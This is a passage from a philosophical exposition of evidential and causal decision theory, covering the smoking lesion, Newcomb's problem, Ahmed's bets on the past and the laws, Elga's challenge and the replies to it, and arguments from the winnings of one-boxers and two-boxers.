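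In the smoking case, the new rule gives the right answer even for someone who can't detect his urge. Suppose the decision provides all the evidence about the predisposition, and slips between decision and act are unrelated to the predisposition. Given that the man decides to smoke, the probability that he has the predisposition is 0.8, whether or not he carries out the decision. Smoking is then worth −790 and abstaining −800, so smoking is ratifiable. Given that he decides to abstain, the probability is 0.2. Smoking is then worth −190 and abstaining −200, so abstaining is not ratifiable.

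This revises Jeffrey's original rule instead of defending it, and it depends on the assumption about slips. Van Fraassen pointed out a difficulty with prisoners who think alike. If whatever might stop one prisoner from confessing after he had decided to confess would probably stop the other too, then his act remains evidence about the other's even when his decision is known. Jeffrey still thought the prisoner should confess, but in that version only silence was ratifiable. By 1983 Jeffrey no longer thought his new rule solved every problem of this kind.

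Sobel finds van Fraassen's example implausible but offers another in which even a complete absence of evidence at the end of deliberation is not enough. A man in a movie theater wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the word "POPCORN" flashes on the screen, too fast for him to notice, if and only if there is popcorn. He thinks he is so suggestible that he will almost certainly go for popcorn if and only if the signal influences him. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn. He should go according to Jeffrey's rule, but stay in his seat according to the disconnection principle.

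Suppose he deliberates as Eells recommends, recalculating as his inclinations change. The first calculation favors going, which makes him more confident that he will go and therefore more confident that there is popcorn. The next calculation then favors going even more. By the end, his act may give him no further evidence about the popcorn, but only because he has talked himself into believing that the vendor has some. The two principles then agree on going, which Sobel thinks is plainly the wrong choice.

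The smoking case is easier for Eells because smoking dominates abstaining, so once the correlation is gone, smoking must come out better. In the popcorn case, neither act dominates. A defender could reply that the man should notice he feels no pull toward the lobby, which is evidence that no signal is flashing. This reply works only if the signal acts through a feeling he can detect, and Sobel can describe a signal that doesn't.

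Jeffrey later tried a different response to Fisher's hypothesis. In the *Decision* example, smokers with the bad form of a gene have a 0.9 chance of continuing to smoke and a 0.2 chance of cancer. With the good form, the chances are 0.5 and 0.01. If a smoker thinks the probability that he has the bad form is 0.3, his probability of cancer is 0.093 given that he continues and 0.025 given that he quits. Quitting then has the higher expected utility, by 1.8 units. But if he were certain which form he had, continuing would have the higher expected utility, by 4.2 units with the bad form and 4.96 with the good form.

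Jeffrey thought that such a smoker was not really making a choice. His genes commit him to continuing at odds of either nine to one or one to one, and he is only finding out which. This would remove the counterexample, but by the same reasoning most human choices would not really be choices, since they too have causes that make one option more likely than another. Jeffrey also admitted that the story persuades people that quitting would be foolish, and it is odd to call someone's choice foolish if he has no choice to make.

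### Bermúdez on real-life cases

If people usually know their own motives, cases like the smoking example may never arise in practice. José Luis Bermúdez defends this conclusion in a chapter of a 2018 collection. Gallow explains in a review of the collection, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, that Bermúdez counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT recommend different acts. Bermúdez argues that in realistic cases, the chooser can gather all the readily available information about the prediction, or whatever else the act might indicate, before deciding. The chooser then learns nothing new from the act, so P(S|A) equals P(S) for every state, and EDT and CDT agree.

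The argument closely resembles the tickle defense, but Gallow notes that Eells wanted to protect EDT from counterexamples, whereas Bermúdez wants to show that nobody faces a Newcomb problem. Bermúdez grants that people make the choices usually given as examples of Newcomb problems. Calvinists believe that God settled long ago who will go to heaven, and that resisting temptation is a sign of being one of those people. Voters may see their own turnout as evidence that like-minded people are turning out too. Bermúdez denies only that EDT and CDT disagree about what these people should do.

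His argument is less convincing for voters than for smokers. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a voter values her candidate's victory at 100, defeat at −100, and the act of voting at −1. She thinks the chance that a single vote will decide the election is about one in 10,000, so the difference her own vote could make is worth roughly 0.02, far less than the 1 she loses by voting. But she thinks one or two percent of her candidate's supporters will reach the same decision as she does, for the same reasons. If the probability of victory given that she votes is more than 0.005 higher than the probability given that she doesn't, she should vote according to EDT.

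She can know her reasons before deciding, but she may not know which choice they will lead her to, and that choice would be her evidence about the other supporters. A person who feels an urge to smoke has evidence about his genes apart from his choice, but she may have to finish deliberating to find out how people like her decide.

The same difficulty arises when two prisoners think alike, as in Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. In the textbook's version, each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets eight years. A prisoner who is 80 percent confident that his partner will do as he does can expect four years if he confesses and 2.4 years if he stays silent. EDT recommends silence, whereas CDT recommends confessing. Prisoners' dilemmas of this kind are the only realistic Newcomb problems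 that Ahmed accepts. He doesn't count them against EDT, because in his view neither answer is obviously wrong.

*Realistic Newcomb Problems* describes a case that an experimenter might actually stage. You have swallowed a pill that stops you from forming memories for a few minutes. You see $10 in a transparent box, and the experimenter tells you that an opaque box contains either $1,000 or nothing. Whatever you take goes to your favorite charity. He says that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that he filled the opaque box only if you left the $10 then. You have seen him predict other people's choices correctly. The commentary suggests that many people would be at least 80 percent confident that he was telling the truth, and that this belief is enough for a Newcomb problem even if the other participants were actors.

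A participant who knew exactly how she was inclined to choose could work out what she probably did yesterday, as Bermúdez requires. But EDT favors leaving the $10 if that choice makes the $1,000 more probable by over 0.01, so her self-knowledge would have to remove almost all of the correlation. The evidence supports the more modest claim in the talk abstract *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* that real conflicts between the two theories are rare and that people can often handle them by changing other parts of the description.

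Even if such cases are rare, that would not settle which principle is correct. A rule that gives bad advice in a coherent example has a problem, whether or not anyone ever faces the situation.

### From the smoker to the predictor

Eells and Jeffrey also applied the defense to Newcomb's problem and concluded that a participant who knows his own beliefs and desires should take both boxes even by Jeffrey's rule. So a philosopher who uses Jeffrey's rule to support one-boxing can't accept the defense in this general form.

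Brian Skyrms showed that evidential deliberation might not reach two-boxing. In his model, which Huttegger sets out, the participant becomes more confident that he will choose whichever act currently looks better by Jeffrey's rule. The difference between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing shrinks to zero as he becomes certain of either act.

For example, let x be his probability of two-boxing and let the gap be 3.2x(1 − x). When he is evenly divided, the gap is 0.8, the same as with a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time. One-boxing looks better while the gap is above 0.001, so he grows more confident that he will one-box. When x has fallen to about 0.0003, the gap is 0.001 and the acts have equal value. If he became any more confident, two-boxing would look better and his confidence would fall back. He therefore remains almost sure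 that he will one-box, but in Skyrms's words "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". He ends up certain of two-boxing only if he starts more than about 99.97 percent confident of it.

Eells replied that an agent who felt some urgency to act would not stay undecided. Huttegger objects that this adds something new to EDT, because the agent's urgency is not part of the preferences he is deliberating about. In Huttegger's own model, learning about one's own attitudes permanently closes the gap, whether or not one becomes certain of an act. The participant then becomes certain of two-boxing from almost any starting point. But Huttegger assumes that self-knowledge eventually removes all the evidence, which Lewis doubted.

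In Newcomb's problem, whether knowing your inclination makes your choice uninformative depends on what the predictor can foresee. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* points out that she predicts the act, not the inclination. Suppose a participant knows that he is inclined to take one box. If the predictor based her forecast only on that inclination, his choice gives him no further evidence about the forecast, and by either principle he should take both boxes. But suppose she can foresee which people with his inclination will change their minds, and is right 90 percent of the time about each choice among them. Then the probability of the million is still 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, so Jeffrey's rule still recommends one-boxing.

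A follower of Jeffrey's rule can therefore smoke and take one box without inconsistency, if he knows his urges and the predictor knows more than he does. But if a gene indicated people's final choices as closely as the predictor does, even after they had examined their own motives, the same reasoning that leads him to take one box would require him to abstain from smoking.

A defender of backtracking counterfactuals can draw a similar distinction. If a man who feels the urge and smokes had instead abstained, perhaps it would have been because he had a sore throat or had made a bet with a friend. Neither change requires different genes, so it is natural to hold his predisposition fixed even when we let the past vary. If a one-boxer had taken both boxes, there would also have been some reason for it, but a good enough predictor would have foreseen that reason and left the opaque box empty.

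Horgan's condition gives this distinction a firmer basis. It requires the chooser to know, without relying on evidence about his act, that the forecast is probably right. The man with the urge has no such knowledge that his act matches his genes, because the probability of a match is 0.9 if he smokes and 0.1 if he abstains. In the predictor case, the probability of a match is 0.9 for both acts.

The distinction fails when the urge is hidden. The probability of a match is then 0.8 for both acts, and the defender must either advise abstaining or explain why he holds the predictor's accuracy fixed but not the gene's. He could point out that a forecast, unlike a gene, is about the choice, much as functional decision theory separates Newcomb's problem from the gum case. But the chooser trusted the predictor because the predictor had a record of matching people's choices, and in the hidden case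 the gene has one too.

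## Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

The disconnection principle also has counterexamples, and the best known come from Arif Ahmed. They rely on determinism, the view that the state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens at every other time. An agent has no influence over the past or the laws, so by the disconnection principle she should hold both fixed when she compares her options. But if determinism is true, only one option is compatible with both. *Decision-making under determinism* treats the difficulty as one of logic. Two facts can together entail what an agent will do even if she controls neither, so she can't hold both fixed and also suppose that she acts differently.

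### A bet on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 risks $1 to win $10, and Bet 2 risks $10 to win $1. She accepts Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that she now lowers her hand.

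| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie is certain that determinism is true, but she also thinks she is free to take either bet. She cares only about the money. Her choice has no influence on what the world was like ten million years ago, so by the disconnection principle P has the same probability p whichever bet she takes:

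U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 dominates Bet 2 and is better by $9 for every value of p. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past did not guarantee that she would lower her hand, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before she chooses, so by Jeffrey's rule Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1.

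If p is 0.5, Bet 1 is worth $4.50 under the disconnection principle, because winning $10 is given a probability of 0.5. Yet Suzie is certain that nobody who takes Bet 1 wins $10. Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist can't dismiss the table as misleading and redraw it with only the two outcomes that can occur. While Suzie is undecided, she gives P some probability, and causal decision theory requires her to use that probability for both bets.

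On Lewis's standard reading of counterfactuals, if Suzie had acted differently, the distant past would have been the same and a small violation of the laws would have changed her act. P would still have the same truth value, because it is worded to refer to the laws as they actually are, so its truth depends only on the distant past.

The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, where many philosophers would still take both boxes. Ahmed reports that everyone he asked about the bet preferred Bet 2, including causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory doesn't really recommend Bet 1. This was an informal poll, but it suggests that the bet troubles even people who aren't troubled by Newcomb's problem. The bet also requires only a belief in determinism, which many serious people hold, rather than a far-fetched predictor.

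The friend argument for two-boxing is much weaker here. A friend who knew whether P was true would rank Bet 1 above Bet 2 in either case. But Suzie will not take Bet 1 if P is true, so she would follow her friend's advice only if P is false, and she would then lose $1. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, by contrast, a participant can take both boxes whatever the opaque box contains, and some who do so find the million.

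A causal theorist could adopt an account of causation like Huw Price's, on which Suzie's act makes a difference to the past state that determined it. The disconnection principle would then allow P to vary with her choice, and would recommend Bet 2. Ahmed objects that on this view, if determinism is true, every human act influences all the past events that determined it, and he doubts that the view is still a theory of causation.

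Another reply is to deny that anyone who acts freely could be in Suzie's position. Ahmed responds with a version in which the laws are only probabilistic. Suppose a past state Q has probability 0.2 given one act and 0.8 given the other:

| | Q is true | Q is false | Probability of Q given the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $3 | −$1 | 0.2 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$3 | 0.8 |

By the disconnection principle, raising her hand is better by $2. By Jeffrey's rule, raising it is worth −$0.20 and lowering it is worth $0.20. But this version is less persuasive than the original. All four outcomes are now possible, so a causal theorist can treat the case like the treatment example, where an act that indicates bad news is still the better choice.

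### A bet on the laws

Ahmed published a companion case in 2013, and Elga gives a simplified version in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021). Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception. An agent can affirm D by raising her hand or deny it by keeping her hand down. Affirming a truth or denying a falsehood is worth 1 to her, an error is worth 0, and she cares about nothing else. She thinks D is more probable than not, so clearly she should affirm it.

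An agent who uses Lewis's standard reading gets a different answer. If D is true and she acts otherwise than she actually does, the past stays the same and some law in D fails. The table shows what each act would be worth, assuming that if D is false, it is false for reasons unconnected with her hand:

| Actual situation | Value of affirming D | Value of denying D |
|---|---|---|
| D is true and she affirms it | 1 | 1 |
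| D is true and she denies it | 0 | 0 |
| D is false | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, she affirms a truth. But if she had denied D, a small violation of one of D's laws would have occurred shortly before her act, so D would have been false and her denial correct. Denying D is therefore never worse than affirming it, and is better if D is false. The difference in expected value equals the probability that D is false, so an agent who is 99 percent sure of D should deny it, by a margin of 0.01.

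The natural repair is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. Affirming D is then worth P(D) and denying it 1 − P(D), so she should affirm it. Cian Dorr has argued for reading counterfactuals this way, and *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* points out that his reading gives the answers Ahmed wants in both bets. On this reading, if Suzie had raised her hand instead of lowering it, the world in 10 million BC would have been slightly different. Ahmed objects that a theory built on this reading relies on counterfactual dependence that isn't causal.

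Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives a counterexample to the repair as well, by rewording Suzie's bet. The new proposition is true if yesterday's state, as it actually was, and the laws, whatever they may be, together guarantee that she lowers her hand. An agent who holds the laws fixed gives this proposition the same probability for both acts, so with the same payoffs as before, she takes the bet that is certain to lose.

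In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) explains that standard theories of counterfactuals have to let either the past or the laws vary, and that each choice causes trouble for causal decision theory (CDT). In *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, McNamara (2024) describes the same difficulty for the version of CDT based on counterfactuals.

### Elga's challenge

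Elga proves that no method of supposing an act avoids the problem these examples show. His proof covers every theory that values an act by its expected utility on the supposition that the agent does it, including Jeffrey's EDT and the main versions of CDT.

Elga pairs the bet on the laws with a Newcomb problem about the past. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900 would, together with D, guarantee that the agent raises her hand now. With the usual amounts, her payoffs are:

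| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Keep hand down | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Keeping her hand down corresponds to two-boxing. It dominates raising her hand, and she cannot influence whether H is true. A causal theorist will want to say that she should keep her hand down here and raise it in the bet on the laws.

No method of supposing allows both if she starts with the same probabilities in the two problems. Write P↑ for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand and P↓ for her probabilities on the supposition that she keeps it down. Then:

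1. If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true. So P↑(H) is at least as great as P↑(D).
2. If she keeps her hand down and H is true, D must be false. So P↓(not D) is at least as great as P↓(H).
3. For affirming D to be better in the bet on the laws, P↑(D) must be greater than P↓(not D).
4. For keeping her hand down to be better in the Newcomb problem, however large the million and however small the thousand, P↓(H) must be at least as great as P↑(H).

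Together these imply that P↑(H) is greater than P↓(H) and also no greater than it, which is impossible.

Elga also shows that an agent can hold both the past and the laws fixed exactly when P(D) is at most one half. If D and H each have the same probability whether she supposes that she raises her hand or that she doesn't, then P(D) is at most P(H), by the first step, and P(H) is at most 1 − P(D), by the second, so P(D) is at most 1 − P(D). If she is instead 90 percent sure of D and keeps that probability fixed, the probability of H must be at least 0.9 on the supposition that she raises her hand and at most 0.1 on the supposition that she doesn't. A one-boxer uses these probabilities with a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time.

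An evidential theorist denies that the agent should keep her hand down in the Newcomb problem. A causal theorist has to give up one of the two verdicts, deny that these are real decisions, or abandon the idea that an act's value is an expectation on the supposition that the agent does it. Elga mentions Adam Bales's hope that someone will find an attractive theory of another kind.

### Fusco's reply

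Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, tries to keep both verdicts. Her argument relies on the fact that an agent's probabilities can change while she deliberates:

1. Elga's proof assumes that the agent evaluates her acts with the same probabilities in both problems.
2. The laws work like a predictor. The agent doesn't know what D predicts about her hand, so the more confident she becomes that she will raise it, the more confident she should be of H if D is true.
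3. By the disconnection principle, the value of an act can depend on how probable the agent thinks each act is, as in "Death in Damascus".
4. The two problems offer different prizes, so deliberation can make her confident that she will raise her hand in one and confident that she will keep it down in the other.
5. She can therefore begin both problems with the same probabilities and still make each choice with different ones.

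According to this reply, Elga has proved that no single set of probabilities can justify both acts, but his proof does not rule out that an agent who starts with a single set could rationally choose both.

Fusco illustrates the difference with an agent who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast that he would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she forecast that he would go. He starts 75 percent confident that she forecast staying, so staying is worth $7.50 to him and going is worth $3.75. As he becomes more confident that he will stay, staying looks even better, and on Skyrms's account of deliberation he ends up certain that he will stay.

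In another problem, the predictor has put $20 in his bank account if she forecast that he would stay, and $5 is waiting for him in Secaucus whatever she forecast. This is a Newcomb problem, and going is better by $5 at every stage. So the same agent stays in one problem and goes in the other, and he finishes with opposite beliefs about the forecast. (Fusco's own theory is more permissive than Skyrms's. It also allows the agent to go to Secaucus in the first problem, because once he is confident that he will go, going looks best.)

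If the agent in Elga's problems faced both problems at once, she would add the payoffs together. If the correct answer about D is worth $2,000, keeping her hand down no longer dominates raising it, because when D is true, raising it earns $2,000 and keeping it down earns only the $1,000. If the correct answer is worth $100, keeping her hand down still dominates. A causal theorist can accept either result.

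Fusco's reply avoids the contradiction in Elga's proof, but the agent still can't hold both the past and the laws fixed. Elga's other result applies to any probabilities that make D more likely than not, including those she has at the end of deliberation. Suppose she is 90 percent sure of D and almost certain that she will raise her hand, so that H is also at least about 90 percent probable. When she imagines keeping her hand down, she has to give up either D or H. To justify affirming D, she must give up H and let the past vary. In the Newcomb problem, she must keep H fixed and let the laws vary. Changing her probabilities during deliberation doesn't explain why she should treat the two problems differently.

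Fusco denies that she needs to say which would have been different, the past or the laws. She points out that an agent who is certain that a deterministic law governs his trip to Secaucus can still get clear advice from deliberating. That may answer Elga, but it doesn't help with Ahmed's bet on the past. As long as Suzie holds P fixed, Bet 1 is better by $9 at every stage of deliberation, and the more confident she becomes that she will take it, the more confident she is that it will lose.

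### Kment's account

Boris Kment thinks causal theorists go wrong by considering combinations of acts and facts that the agent knows to be impossible. He starts with the facts that her decision does not affect, which include the laws of nature and, unless causation can run backwards, the whole past. She may not know what these facts are. When she evaluates an act, she should assume that these facts leave her able to do it, and then ask what outcome the act would have, given those facts.

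His reasoning resembles the friend argument. He thinks an agent should defer to a better-informed version of herself who knows all the unaffected facts. But if those facts rule out an act, even the better-informed version can't say how good the act would be without imagining that some of the facts were false. So the agent should consider only the cases in which the unaffected facts allow the act.

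Kment proves that this account combines the two established theories. Let d be the probability that the unaffected facts determine whether the agent does A, on the assumption that they allow A. Then:

U(A) = d × (value of A by EDT) + (1 − d) × (value of A by CDT)

She calculates the EDT value assuming that the facts determine whether she does A, and the CDT value assuming that they don't.

Suzie is certain of determinism, so d is 1 for both bets. If the past and the laws allow her to take Bet 1, they guarantee that she takes it, so P is false and the bet is worth −$1. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 is worth $1, so she should take Bet 2.

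In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on what the participant believes about determinism. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and at the start the participant thinks that each choice and each forecast is equally likely:

| Participant's view | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that unaffected facts determine the choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Certain that they do not | $500,000 | $501,000 |
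| Evenly divided | $663,333 | $337,667 |

In the last row, d is one third for each act, because a participant who assumes that the facts allow one-boxing rules out the cases in which they determine two-boxing. One-boxing is far better in that row, and on these assumptions it stays better as long as the participant's confidence in determinism is above about 0.2 percent. Kment presents his theory as a hybrid, but almost anyone who follows it and takes determinism seriously would one-box in this example.

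Kment discusses an objection about a sudden jump in these values. If the participant is certain that the unaffected facts give one of the acts a chance of 0.9999, the middle row applies. If she is certain that they give it a chance of 1, and so determine it, the top row applies. A tiny difference in physics reverses the choice and changes the values by hundreds of thousands of dollars, although the predictor is no more accurate. Kment replies that we should expect the jump, because both acts are compatible with the facts when the chance is 0.9999, but only one is under determinism. This explains where the jump comes from, but a two-boxer can still ask why a remote possibility of acting differently should matter so much when the money and the predictor's record are the same.

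His account also has an awkward result in a version of the bet on the laws. An agent in a room with three blackboards knows that exactly one carries a true message, and has these probabilities:

| Message | Probability |
|---|---|
| D is true, and the past guarantees that she denies D | 0.6 |
| D is true, and the past guarantees that she affirms D | 0.1 |
| D is false, and nothing determines what she does | 0.3 |

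She is 70 percent sure that D is true. To evaluate affirming D, she sets aside the top message, which leaves D with a probability of 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. To evaluate denying D, she sets aside the middle message, which leaves a probability of 0.3/0.9, or one third, that D is false. By Kment's rule, she should deny D.

Kment finds this plausible on reflection. But Ahmed's original bet counted against CDT because denying a law that one thinks is probably true seemed absurd, and Kment's rule also recommends doing so here. Jeffrey's rule does not, because in Kment's example the agent's choice is no evidence about D, so affirming D is worth 0.7 and denying it 0.3.

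### Treating an act as both open and determined

James Joyce defends CDT by questioning whether these cases are decisions. If D is true, the past and the laws rule out one of the agent's apparent options, although she doesn't know which. Joyce argues that she then has no real choice, so she should deliberate as if D were false, even if she is confident that it is true. In a version of Ahmed's bet on the past, she would take the dominant bet.

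However, even if determinism is true, an agent can regard an act as open in the sense that she doesn't yet know what she will do and her reasoning will settle it. Kment asks why the past couldn't determine an act by determining that the agent genuinely decides to do it. Ahmed adds that if CDT applied only to undetermined choices, any evidence for determinism would be evidence that the theory doesn't apply to us, whereas decision theory ought to guide the choices people actually face.

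Kment also describes a bet in which following Joyce's advice would be reckless. The agent is almost certain that determinism is true, and she must choose between these bets:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet on indeterminism | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

If she considers only the right-hand column, she bets on indeterminism to gain one dollar, at the near-certain cost of a million. Joyce could exempt this case, but he would need to explain why determinism matters here and not in Ahmed's bets.

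Solomon, in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, traces the problem to the expected-utility formula. If an act and a state are inconsistent, no outcome contains both, so the pair has no sensible utility. The reasoning behind two-boxing still gives such pairs a weight above zero, so the sum includes a term with no defined value.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, accept that agents can face real choices under determinism and try to save CDT by leaving such terms out. When the agent is certain that an act could lead to an outcome only if the actual laws were broken, she ignores that outcome and increases the weights of the others in proportion. In Suzie's case this removes the $10 prize from Bet 1 and the $10 loss from Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. They also hope to keep two-boxing in every Newcomb problem, but Solomon, in *Causal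 Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that they can. Their proposal doesn't cover the bet on the laws. For that case, *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests either allowing impossible worlds into the theory of counterfactuals or describing the problem cases more carefully.

Kment tests their rule by adding a coin to the bet on the past. Yesterday someone tossed a coin that lands tails 60 percent of the time, and the agent hasn't seen the result. P is again the proposition that the past and the actual laws guarantee that she doesn't raise her hand. If she raises it, she wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she keeps it down, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. She is certain of determinism, so if she raises her hand, P is false and she wins only if the coin landed heads, which gives her a 0.4 chance of winning. If she keeps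 it down, P is true and she wins if the coin landed tails, which gives her a 0.6 chance.

Winning and losing are both possible whichever act she chooses, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes neither. If P has probability p, raising her hand is worth 0.4 + 0.6p and keeping it down is worth 0.6p, so the rule recommends raising it. To get the right answer, she has to give P a probability of 0 when she evaluates raising her hand and 1 when she evaluates keeping it down. The disconnection principle forbids this because it makes the probability of a past state vary with an act that does not cause it.

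## Whether the winnings show which principle is right

The backtracking principle gives advice that its opponents find foolish in cases of hidden causes, as does the disconnection principle in bets on the past. Some philosophers have tried to settle the dispute by comparing winnings. In Newcomb's problem, most one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and most two-boxers leave with $1,000. One-boxers ask why two-boxers end up poorer if two-boxing is the rational choice.

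### The argument and its premises

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price gave a careful version of this argument in 2012, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reproduces almost word for word:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT recommends an option that foreseeably does worse.

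Ahmed and Price infer that one-boxing is rational. This assumes that a rational agent chooses the option that everyone knows does better on average.

Two-boxers accept the first step, which follows from the predictor's accuracy. The third step may mean either that the people who take one box end up with more, which two-boxers also accept, or that a given participant would get more by taking one box, which they deny.

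Stating the argument in terms of "expected return" does not help, because the premise that a rational agent maximizes expected return assumes what causal theorists deny. With a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, the expected return is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that these figures are the expected utilities that EDT uses.

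Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Erica suggests imagining that each of them makes the same choice over and over, so that each player's average winnings almost certainly approach her expected return. Chloe replies that they would be playing in different long runs, because the million is there in 90 percent of Erica's rounds and only 10 percent of her own. In Erica's run, two-boxing would have averaged $901,000. In Chloe's run, one-boxing would have averaged $100,000. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more in either run, and Erica comes out ahead only if we compare her average in one with Chloe's in the other. Erica uses Jeffrey's conditional probabilities as weights, and Chloe uses unconditional ones, as Lewis does. Repeating the game makes the averages more certain, but Erica and Chloe still disagree about which averages to compare.

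### Less money to begin with

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because when they chose, "there were no millions to be had." On his account, the predictor had reserved the riches for people who would choose irrationally. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects to one way of putting this reply, because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to one-box, whatever their reasons, rational or not.

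Lewis did not expect to convince one-boxers. He tried to design a problem that would put them in his own position. In it, the predictor announces that she will leave a million only for people she expects to choose irrationally by Jeffrey's rule. If one-boxing is the irrational choice, then it is strong evidence of the million, which makes it rational by that rule. The same contradiction arises if two-boxing is the irrational choice. If the two choices are tied, the predictor never leaves a million, so two-boxing is better, which contradicts the tie. So no such problem is possible, and one-boxers can consistently deny that a predictor could knowingly impoverish people who are rational by their rule. Lewis called the result a standoff.

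Wells supports the two-boxer with a case in which the money depends on eye color. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she judges that the participant has blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes and always takes one box, while Green has green eyes and always takes both. Blue becomes much richer, but only because of her eyes, and she forgoes $1,000 each time by taking only one box. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor scans for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have, that property explains their wealth.

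The comparison shows that a richer group may be choosing badly. But Blue knows her eye color, so her choice gives her no evidence about the money, and by Jeffrey's rule she should take both boxes. A Newcomb participant does not know what the scan found, and his choice is evidence of the result. A one-boxer can therefore agree with Wells about Blue and still favor taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

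In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed attacks the reply about opportunities with a standard example from the free will debate. A man does something for his own reasons, while an onlooker who can foresee his choices stands ready to force him if he is going to do otherwise. Many philosophers say the man had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who says this can't also defend two-boxers by saying they had no opportunity to make more than $1,000. That defense holds the predictor's actual forecast fixed. If we also hold the onlooker's actual forecast fixed, she would not have intervened, so the man could have acted differently. A two-boxer can accept that the man could have acted differently, but must then reject what many philosophers say about the example.

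### When the contents are visible

Gibbard and Harper gave one-boxers a reason to be cautious about arguing that their greater winnings show they chose rationally. In their variant, the participant sees what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000, and both EDT and CDT recommend taking it. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so followers of both theories usually get only $1,000. The people who usually get the million are those who would leave the $1,000 even after seeing what is in the opaque box. If greater winnings proved that a choice was rational, EDT would therefore be as mistaken as CDT.

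In Gallow's dialogue, Erica once played a game like this and found the box empty. Another player, Fred, found the million and left the $1,000 behind. Erica agrees that Fred chose badly, although he ended up richer than her. She says the comparison is unfair because she and Fred had different evidence and so faced different choices, whereas she and Chloe had the same evidence. Her answer is consistent, but it commits her to accepting that a person can be richer because of what the predictor put in front of him. Chloe can then ask why different evidence about the boxes makes a comparison unfair when different contents do not.

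Greene concludes that the success of evidential reasoners "does not generalize." He suggests treating decision theory as a science that tests what produces good results, and asks what the experimenter should vary:

| What varies | What stays fixed | Newcomb's problem | Contents visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act does not cause | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The act | Only what the act gives no evidence about | One box | Both boxes |
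| The decision theory a person uses | Everything the theory does not cause | One box | One box |

The top row corresponds to the disconnection principle, and the middle row to the backtracking principle. Greene prefers to test decision theories, because using a theory that recommends one-boxing causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. The same test favors smoking in the hidden-gene case, because a person's decision theory has no effect on her genes. But if the predictor made the forecast before the participant was born, the participant's decision theory could not have caused it. Greene sets such cases aside as irrelevant to the participant's rationality.

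A two-boxer can answer that a profitable way of thinking may still lead to foolish acts. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* imagines a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. People would be better off being irrational, but that would not make their irrational acts rational. Greene excludes cases that reward or punish people for the decision theory they use. Newcomb's predictor considers only which boxes a person will take, so Newcomb's problem is a fairer test of decision theories than the demon case, but a two-boxer still has no reason to judge his act by the theory that led to it.

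### Wells's coin toss

Wells accepts that wealth can indicate rational choice when people have equal opportunities. But equal opportunities are hard to arrange in Newcomb's problem. If a regular one-boxer and a regular two-boxer each found the million half the time, the predictor would be right about each only half the time. Wells therefore builds a case in which a fair coin determines the contents of the box before the predictor arrives.

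If the coin lands heads, the box contains a check for $6,000. If it lands tails, the box contains an invoice for $4,000. The participant must either take the box for free or buy it for $3,000:

| | Check | Invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Take it for free | $6,000 | −$4,000 |
| Buy it | $3,000 | −$7,000 |

Buying costs $3,000 and changes nothing, so it looks absurd. After the coin toss, the predictor forecasts whether the participant will buy and sets a light. She turns it on if the box contains the check and she forecast that he would take it for free. She turns it off if the box contains the invoice and she forecast that he would buy. Otherwise she tosses another coin to decide. The participant may look at the light for free before he chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

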